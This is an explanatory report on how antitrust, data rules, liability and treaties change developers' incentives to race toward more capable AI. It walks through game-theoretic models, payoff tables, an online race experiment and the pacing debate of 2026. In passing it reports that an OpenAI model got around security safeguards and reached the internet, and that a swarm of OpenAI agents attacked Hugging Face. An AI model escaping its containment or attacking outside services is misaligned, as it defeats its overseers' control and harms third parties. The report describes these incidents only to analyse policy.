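# How competition law, data rules, liability and treaties affect the race to develop AI

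## Developers, states and the laws that could slow a race

In an AI race, companies and the states that host them compete to build more capable AI systems, and each gains by getting there early. This can push them all to move faster and take more risk than they would choose if one rule bound everyone. Competition law, data rules, liability and treaties all change how much a competitor gains by moving fast. Not all of them encourage caution, and legislators wrote most of them to address other problems.

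Only a few companies, here called developers, build the most capable general AI models. On September 29, 2026, the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary American agreement on safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead that month, expected the other American companies to struggle to catch up, and thought China was far behind. This is one commentator's view, and a single new model can change the order.

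In the summer of 2026 people inside these companies began to call publicly for *pacing*, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, or pausing. In a letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and did not ask for an immediate stop. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for slowing down now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each developer, a step Anthropic adopted at once. Common safety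 standards and limits on speed among developers in democracies would follow, perhaps with an antitrust waiver, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

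### What turns competition into a race

Most competition is not a race. Two bus companies that serve the same street, for example, may compete on fares and clean seats, but neither gains by driving fast. A price war like this hurts the companies but mostly helps their customers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). Competition law exists partly to keep such rivalry going.

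Suppose two bus companies serve the same street, and the people waiting at the stops board whichever bus comes first. Their fares are the *prize*, which goes to whoever leads, on top of what each company earns from its regular customers. The *first-mover advantage* is how much arriving earlier raises a company's chance of winning and keeping that prize. It is large if everybody takes the first bus, and small if most people hold a pass for one company. Driving faster moves passengers from one company to the other without adding new ones. It also makes a crash more likely, and a crash would close the street to both companies and hurt people who ride with neither. When a company decides how fast to drive, it considers its own losses from a crash but not the danger its speed adds for everybody else, which is the *hazard externality*.

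Suppose two bus companies compete for passengers on the same route. A speed limit that the police enforce on both companies is a *common rule*. If only one company promises to drive slowly, that is a *unilateral measure*, and its rival will probably reach the stops first and pick up the passengers.

In the study of AI, *hazard* means the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. In his model, a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the future profits of all developers, but each developer considers only its own losses. The model excludes losses to the public. A common rule that developers chose in their own interest would therefore account for the harm they do to one another, but could still allow development that is too fast for everyone else.

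Askell and colleagues define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company. The reward can come from patents or secrecy, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from securing scarce chips, data and researchers early. The race need not end, since companies can also compete perpetually to stay ahead. But how much companies gain by being first in AI is an open question. Followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that late movers often do better. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to rush, and there is less of a race for the law to slow.

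A large reward for being early does not necessarily ruin safety. Drug companies want to reach the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. The comparison does not test this explanation, but it is a reason to think that the law can change how dangerous a race becomes without ending it.

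Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, through a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as they might on price. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's hiring. He concedes that a company has the most influence of this kind when it is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

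### Two payoff tables

A simple calculation shows how the prize and the hazard combine. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. Each has an ordinary business worth 5, and a single prize is worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each expects 5 + 5 = 10. If only one races, it takes the prize. The numbers are invented, and they cover only the developers' potential gains, leaving out the public's potential losses.

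If each developer that races creates a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys both businesses, racing alone is worth 80 percent of 15, or 12, and leaves the restrained rival with 80 percent of 5, or 4. If both race, they have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of avoiding catastrophe, and each has an expected payoff of 6.4. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Hazard of 20 percent per racer | B holds back | B races |
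|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 4 | 6.4, 6.4 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A does better by racing whether B holds back (12 against 10) or races (6.4 against 4). The same holds for B, so both race and get 6.4 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent per racer and change nothing else.

| Hazard of 40 percent per racer | B holds back | B races |
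|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 3 | 3.6, 3.6 |

If its rival holds back, a player now does better by holding back too (10) than by racing (9). If its rival races, it still does better by racing (3.6) than by holding back (3). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but can each leave to catch a hare alone. Both players can settle on restraint, or both can get stuck racing because neither trusts the other.

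The two situations need different laws. In the stag hunt, a developer will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Askell and colleagues weight each payoff by the probability that the other side cooperates, and with the numbers above, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 38 percent likely to do so. Inspections, published records, or permission for rivals to talk might provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence doesn't help, because A gains 2 by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. The law has to change the payoffs instead. A penalty of 3 on any developer that races would be enough, if the developer expected to pay it. Askell and colleagues note that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

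Which of the two tables applies depends on the hazard that the developers *believe* in, and they may disagree. Suppose A believes the hazard is 20 percent and B believes it is 40 percent. A will race whatever B does. B would have held back if its rival shared its belief, but it expects A to race and so races too. One optimist is enough to prevent cooperation in the stag hunt, so trustworthy evidence about danger can matter as much as trust in a rival's intentions.

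Developers make these choices repeatedly, and the threat of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, because a player who cheats now loses the other side's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues think that payoff tables for a single round therefore make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak. They also warn that very rapid AI progress would bring developers closer to a single round, with little time to retaliate. A company can cut its safety work only slightly, or without quite meaning to, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept its word.

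Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the public statements do not settle which table is closer to the truth. The employees' complaint about pressure not to slow down alone fits both tables, since holding back alone is a developer's worst result in each. A chief executive's offer to slow down if others do also proves little. A developer in a stag hunt would make that offer sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would make it too, because it gains whenever its rival holds back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related worry about Amodei's essay, which is that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

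In Gan's model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Even at the pace that is best for the developers as a group, each could gain by speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. This result depends on the prize, hazard and racing speed he assumes, which he presents as a scenario rather than as estimates, but it is still a reason not to rely on promises alone.

### Companies under one government, states under none

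A and B could be two companies or two states. The difference is whether a higher authority can change the numbers. When two developers operate in one country, its legislature can fine them, inspect them, or set the same limit for both. Two states have no such authority over them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state. Amodei's plan makes the same distinction. He wants developers in democracies to accept common limits with their governments' help, but hopes only for an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be difficult to verify.

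The two races also affect each other. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a strict law in one country may lead governments to compete by offering milder ones. A government that believes it is in a race has another reason not to restrict its own developers. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", a claim that there is a prize and that the winner keeps it. Whether the United States and China are in fact racing is disputed.

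Four kinds of law affect these incentives. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids cartels, abuse of dominance and harmful mergers. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could decide that an agreement to slow AI development does so. Data rules limit what data a developer may collect and use, or require it to share the data it has. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards, so a developer bears some of the risk that it would otherwise leave to others. Treaties bind the states that consent to them, and are the only one of the four that can put rival governments under a common rule.

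## What a developer gains by going faster

A developer that speeds up earns its profits sooner and is more likely to win the race, while others bear part of the added danger. Economists have built models that weigh these gains and losses, which help to show which part of the incentive to race a law could change. The models rest on very little data, and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

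### The first formal model

The formal argument begins with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

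How much safety the teams give up depends on how many there are, their *enmity*, and how widely their capabilities vary. Enmity is how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If some teams are far more capable than others, cutting corners rarely changes who wins, so teams gain little from it.

If two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, the formula in the report gives a safety level of one half at full enmity, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of one half, both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A law that made losing the race less painful could therefore make the race safer, even if it didn't mention safety.

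Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the same example at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race, and a leader that sees a close second does the same.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. Only the winner can cause a catastrophe in the model, although in reality a losing developer can too.

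### The price of a month's delay

In Gan's November 2026 model, every developer poses a danger, and he asks what would make one of them wait. The race starts when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a system surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each developer decides once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a larger share lets it finish sooner.

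Waiting can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. But waiting also means running dangerous systems for longer. In this model, if safety research produced no knowledge, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

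Gan measures danger by *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly hazards. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. When he writes that a month of delay cuts hazard by 8.3 percent, he means that it subtracts 0.083 from the sum, which would lower the probability from 75 to about 73 percent.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are equally far along, and A considers waiting one more month while B and C carry on. The delay would hurt A in two ways.

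First, the developer's profits arrive a month later. This costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent (3 percent a year).

Second, A becomes less likely to win the prize. The size of the drop depends on κ (kappa), which measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. If κ is zero, the winner is random and speed does not matter, while if κ is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan's baseline is 0.075, at which a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a one-month delay lowers A's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent.

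The value of this loss depends on π, the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn. Gan sets π at 0.5, the proportion used in the previous section's payoff tables, so the prize is worth as much as the three ordinary businesses together. A's lower chance of winning then costs it 2.5 percent of its expected future profits. With the 0.25 percent for discounting, the month costs A 2.75 percent.

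A will therefore wait only if the month takes at least 2.75 percent off the hazard from its own systems. These systems produce a third of the industry's hazard, so if all three developers waited, the cut would be three times as large, or 8.25 percent. This is the hurdle, the cut in hazard that a developer demands before it accepts one more month of delay. With *N* for the number of developers, the general formula is:

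hurdle = *N* × [*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π / *N*] = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

In the baseline this comes to 3 × 0.25 percent, plus 7.5 percent × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together. Their chances of winning don't change, since the prize still goes to one of them, and the only loss from a month's delay is the 0.25 percent for discounting. As a group, they would accept the delay if it cut the industry's hazard by more than that, while a racing developer would require a cut 33 times as large.

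If a month's wait by all three developers would cut the industry's hazard by 3 percent, they should wait together, because they would gain 3 percent and lose 0.25 percent. If A waited alone, it would gain 1 percent and lose 2.75 percent, so it carries on, and so do B and C.

The 8.3 percent has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent, which would remain under a common rule. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 percent, because A does not count the protection its caution gives to the profits of B and C. The remaining 7.5 percent comes from the contest for the prize.

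### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The contest makes up most of the hurdle, but it may not cause most of the danger. To find out, Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality from the model one at a time and measures how far the probability of catastrophe falls. He does this under two assumptions about how dangerous development at full speed is. One is 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other is 25 percent, from forecasters who estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

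| | 75 percent danger at full speed | 25 percent danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, racing | 75% | 25% |
| Probability of catastrophe, common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hurdle for a racing developer, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

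The "gap" is the difference in probability between racing and the common rule. In the more dangerous case, the probability is 75 percent under racing and 5.8 percent under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, which closes most of the gap. If the contest stays but each developer has to count all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

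The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if each gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from the contest. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect. The contest matters more on average at 75 percent, and the hazard externality matters more at 25 percent.

In this model, a common rule for all developers nearly halts capability research. Developers would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into it, compared with 50 percent when they race, and would take 69 months to do what now takes 18. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, it cannot lower the probability of catastrophe below about 47 percent in the more dangerous case. To get most of the benefit, a legislature would have to keep a very strict rule in force for years.

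The weakest point in these illustrative results is κ, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then picks the κ that makes this each developer's best choice. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percent of the 8.3 percent hurdle, so the contest has to account for the rest. If developers race for another reason, such as believing the danger is small, this method overstates the strength of the contest.

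The fitted κ also depends heavily on the assumed danger. In the less dangerous case, the 1.7 percent hurdle implies a κ of about 0.01. A year's head start would then improve a developer's odds by only about 12 percent, whereas in the baseline it multiplies them by 2.5. If the danger is below about 12 percent, the assumed speed can be explained without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though he expects his figure to be higher than theirs because it is for development at full speed.

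The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers along the way and any change of speed in response to a rival. It comes from a working paper by a single author, who used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He states that he checked all the output. Readers can verify the hurdle by hand, as above, but would need to run the code to verify the probabilities.

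### When rivals can watch and respond

The answer changes when developers can respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from a standstill to a maximum speed. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capability is above the threshold. Pacing here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

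Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a lower rate β. Safety moves at a speed *g*, as a fraction of the maximum, so a firm that races gains 1 − *g* more capability in each period than one that paces. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. The hazard is smaller than the growth in profit that both would give up by pacing, so each prefers racing together to pacing together.
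- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last, much as in the stag hunt of the previous section.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing by both firms cannot last. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so pacing would be stable if the firms could reach it. But against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it keeps racing for a gain of 1.5 percent.

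When the hazard is low, racing suits both firms, so they face no dilemma between themselves and would not slow down even if they were allowed to coordinate. The public might still want them to slow down, because it bears losses that do not reduce the firms' profits. A legislature would then have to impose a limit or make the firms pay for the harm.

Gan's developers race even though the hazard in his baseline is high. This is partly because they choose their speed once and cannot punish a rival that speeds up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing. It is also because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can avoid all danger by staying at the safety threshold. They add that if safety is already far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting for it and races for good. If AI capabilities got that far ahead of safety some time ago, we should expect less voluntary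 restraint than the three cases above suggest.

A threat to respond to a breach works only if rivals can see the breach, and developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival observes it. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development and a model stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races during those months, while its rival keeps pace with safety, will be three months of full-speed work ahead when the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot take away the lead or the extra profit that comes with it.

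The longer a developer can hide that it has sped up, the more it gains by cheating. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay before others find out. At middling risk, if the hazard never rises too far, pacing holds only if the delay is below a certain length. At high risk, it can hold however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators placed inside a developer could shorten the delay, and give as an example METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This is a reason to favor the step Anthropic adopted in September that does not depend on the evaluators finding anything unsafe.

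Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. The teams in Armstrong's model have made no agreement and cannot respond to one another, so they learn only how hard they must push to win. Once firms are pacing, they can use the same information to see who has stopped pacing. Disclosure is therefore most useful when firms are already showing some restraint, and could do harm when they are showing none.

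### How people behave in a race game

None of these models rests on observed behavior, but an experiment from July 2026 offers a small test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

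The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 7 on average. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and expect about 99 points.

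Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also preregistered a prediction that a person's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe choices, and it did not. They added the 10 percent group later, and its players took significantly more risks than the others.

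The finding in the title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players imitated their opponents. In one version, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the effect is smaller and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

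The evidence about falling behind is weaker and does not fully support the paper's title. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely to choose it again.

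The experiment is still evidence against the idea that enough danger will make competitors careful on their own. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, at a maximum risk of 90 percent, the stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. If the players did imitate each other, their behavior fits models in which rivals can respond to each other better than it fits Gan's model, in which they cannot. But the players were competing for only £2. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment does not test the hazard externality.

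### Developers that held back alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one developer of three adopts the very slow pace of the common rule and the other two choose their own. The two rivals also slow down, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. With one competitor nearly out of the race, each already has about an even chance of winning, so a further head start adds less to its expected gain. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if the rule bound all three. Restraint by one developer thus achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would.

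By Gan's formulas, a developer that does this would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. If it took the milder step of cutting capability research from 50 to 10 percent, it would achieve 30 percent of what the same cut would achieve if every developer made it.

So no developer should be expected to promise this. Anthropic had made a promise of this kind, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

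Yet both leading American developers then slowed down voluntarily. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed *pretraining* its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the delay to safety and security concerns.

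Anthropic's delay is the better test, because no incident forced it. Amodei's essay, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By a rough estimate from Gan's formula, if three developers were level and one finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 31 percent with the baseline κ of 0.075, and hardly at all with the κ of 0.01.

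*A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the delay probably set Anthropic back even less. Anthropic also made changes that could last longer. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Moving staff is closer to what Gan means by restraint than a short delay is, because it changes how much of a developer's effort goes into speed.

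The pauses do not prove that developers can slow down without a law. A developer that fears the theft of its model, or a scandal, can have reason to stop for a few weeks even if the harm would fall only on itself. Both companies were also near the front at the time, by Alberto's account, and the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes pauses to let a rival catch up. Anthropic's change of policy in February is further reason for doubt, because the company gave up its duty to pause when pausing would set it back too far, and kept only the freedom to pause at other times. Such a duty would matter most when rivals are close, and neither company has taken one on.

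### What each law could change

Competition law can affect every part of the contest. Merger control affects *N*, the number of rivals. Rules against the abuse of dominance can reduce π by limiting what the winner may do with its lead, or reduce κ by making it easier for customers to switch to a later product. In Gan's more dangerous case, halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and halving π has nearly the same effect. An antitrust waiver could let rivals agree on a common rule, but it would not by itself make them keep to it.

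Data rules act mainly on κ. A short head start can grow into a lasting one if early users supply data that improves the product and attracts more users (a data feedback loop). Limits on collecting data could weaken this loop, but they could also protect a leader that collected its data before the limits took effect. A duty to share data or publish findings would help followers catch up, so arriving first would matter less.

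Liability changes how much of the hazard a developer takes into account. If A had to pay for the losses that its own systems cause B and C, its hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 2.75 percent a month. That is still 11 times the hurdle under a common rule, because the developers would still be competing. Liability could also make A take harm to the public into account, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that did so would find it easier to pace.

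Requiring more safety research does not reduce what a developer gains by going faster. In Gan's model, developers race harder when the share of computing power that each spends on safety rises from 5 to 25 percent. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but under a common rule with the same safety spending it would be 4 percent. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. In their model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the threshold moves faster and firms give up less growth by keeping to it.

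A treaty could lower the hurdle to 0.25 percent by extending a common rule to developers in different countries, but only if it covered every developer with a real chance at the prize. Its inspectors would also have to find a secret breach before the lead it produced was worth the risk of getting caught.

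## Mergers, monopoly and the number of rivals

Competition law can make an AI race slower or faster. When it stops a winner from keeping a monopoly, the prize shrinks and developers have less reason to hurry. But it also stops rivals from merging, which keeps more of them in the race. In the bus example, if one company bought the other, nobody would race to the stops, but passengers would have to accept whatever fare the remaining company set.

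*Merger control* lets an authority or a court block a purchase that would substantially reduce competition. The law against *abuse of dominance*, which Americans call monopolization, bars a company with great market power from shutting out rivals by unfair means, such as contracts that prevent its partners from dealing with anyone else.

### Why more rivals can make a race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so making its AGI less likely to cause "doom", an existential catastrophe, also makes the firm less likely to build AGI first.

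If more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. One likely reason is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, and a firm with many rivals probably won't.

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm that builds AGI can expect to gain from doing so. Above that size, all the firms keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

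Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, every firm loses 30 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner expects 60 percent of 10 minus 40 percent of 30, which is −6, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm expects −12, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. It therefore races to reduce its expected loss from 12 to 6. If the chance of doom were 20 percent, winning would be worth 2. The winner breaks even at 25 percent, so the market passes its critical size when it has enough firms to push the chance of doom above that level.

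This helps explain why some company leaders warn about AGI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule for the whole industry could make every firm better off, so calling for one need not be altruistic or hypocritical.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors look at four policies:

- **Consolidation**, which leaves fewer firms, reduces the pressure to cut safety.
- **Limits on resources**, such as computing power, always delay AGI. But when there are few firms, giving each of them more can make AGI safer, because they spend some of it on safety. Above the critical market size, the effect on safety reverses.
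- **Commitments** to go slowly can help if rivals believe them, since the rivals then slow down too.
- **A cautious public project** adds a competitor, but one that puts safety before speed. It can lead private firms to be more careful.

The researchers claim only that these policies can improve welfare "in some environments", and their results come from theory, not from measurements of what AI companies do. The finding about resources is still a useful warning, because a legislature that limits computing power without knowing how many serious competitors there are could delay AGI but also make it more dangerous.

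### Two, three or four developers

Gan also finds that more developers make a race more dangerous. He fixes the prize at three times one developer's ordinary business and changes only the number of developers.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
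| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Adding a developer raises the hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a developer requires to wait another month, because each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the industry's hazard and has one more rival to beat to the prize. With four developers, each devotes as much computing power to capability research as the model allows, given that 5 percent must go to safety.

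With a single developer, the formula gives a hurdle of 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule, and this is the safety argument for a monopoly. The argument holds only if no serious rival remains abroad. Even then, a monopolist has no more reason than any other developer to take harm to the public into account.

In his table, Gan assumes that four developers are no more dangerous than two if they all go at the same speed. If each developer adds a fixed amount of danger instead, his formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. Beyond three, each developer has so little chance of winning that the prize matters less to it relative to the ordinary business it could lose in a catastrophe, and it may therefore race less hard. Total danger still rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculates, from one to five, because more systems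 can go wrong. He warns that this is a numerical result and that other assumptions could reverse it.

The number of developers also affects whether rivals slow down when one developer does. In Gan's model, they follow a slight slowdown only if the prize is large enough. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be worth more than three times one developer's ordinary business, and with four, more than eight times. Below these levels, the rivals speed up. So the commitments that Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors recommend are more likely to work between two developers than among four.

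Neither model describes a real merger very well. In Gan's model, removing a developer also removes its chips, whereas a company that buys a rival keeps the rival's chips and engineers. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closer, because its firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Neither model shows how a merger might change the size of the prize.

### A smaller prize or fewer rivals

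A merger that removes a rival can also make winning more profitable, because the winner faces less competition afterwards. Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If three developers become two and the prize stays the same size, the prize makes up 60 percent of everything the two stand to earn, and the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 5.0 percent. If the prize grows to 90 percent of those earnings, the hurdle falls only to about 7.3 percent, so most of the benefit of having one fewer rival is lost.

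Suppose instead that an authority blocks the merger and enforces the law against abuse of dominance firmly enough to cut the prize from half of what the three developers stand to earn to a quarter. The hurdle then drops to 4.5 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent that Gan finds for two developers. On these numbers, a government that wants a slower race could leave all three companies in place and make winning less valuable.

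It is much less clear that competition law can halve the prize. A court can forbid exclusive contracts or make a company deal with its rivals, but these measures reduce only the commercial part of the prize. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should assume leading developers believe the winner will decide humanity's fate. If they believe this, the prospect of an antitrust suit won't slow them much.

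Competition authorities may also act too late. RAND, an American research organization, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes permanent. The leader would earn more from its AI, invest the money in better AI, and move further ahead. Eventually, neither competition nor a change of policy would let the others catch up. Nobody knows whether AI will work this way. If developers think it will, they have a strong reason to hurry, and an authority would have to limit the gains from such a lead before any developer had one.

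### The case for keeping several developers

Competition can also make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training, and each business negotiates a fee with the provider.

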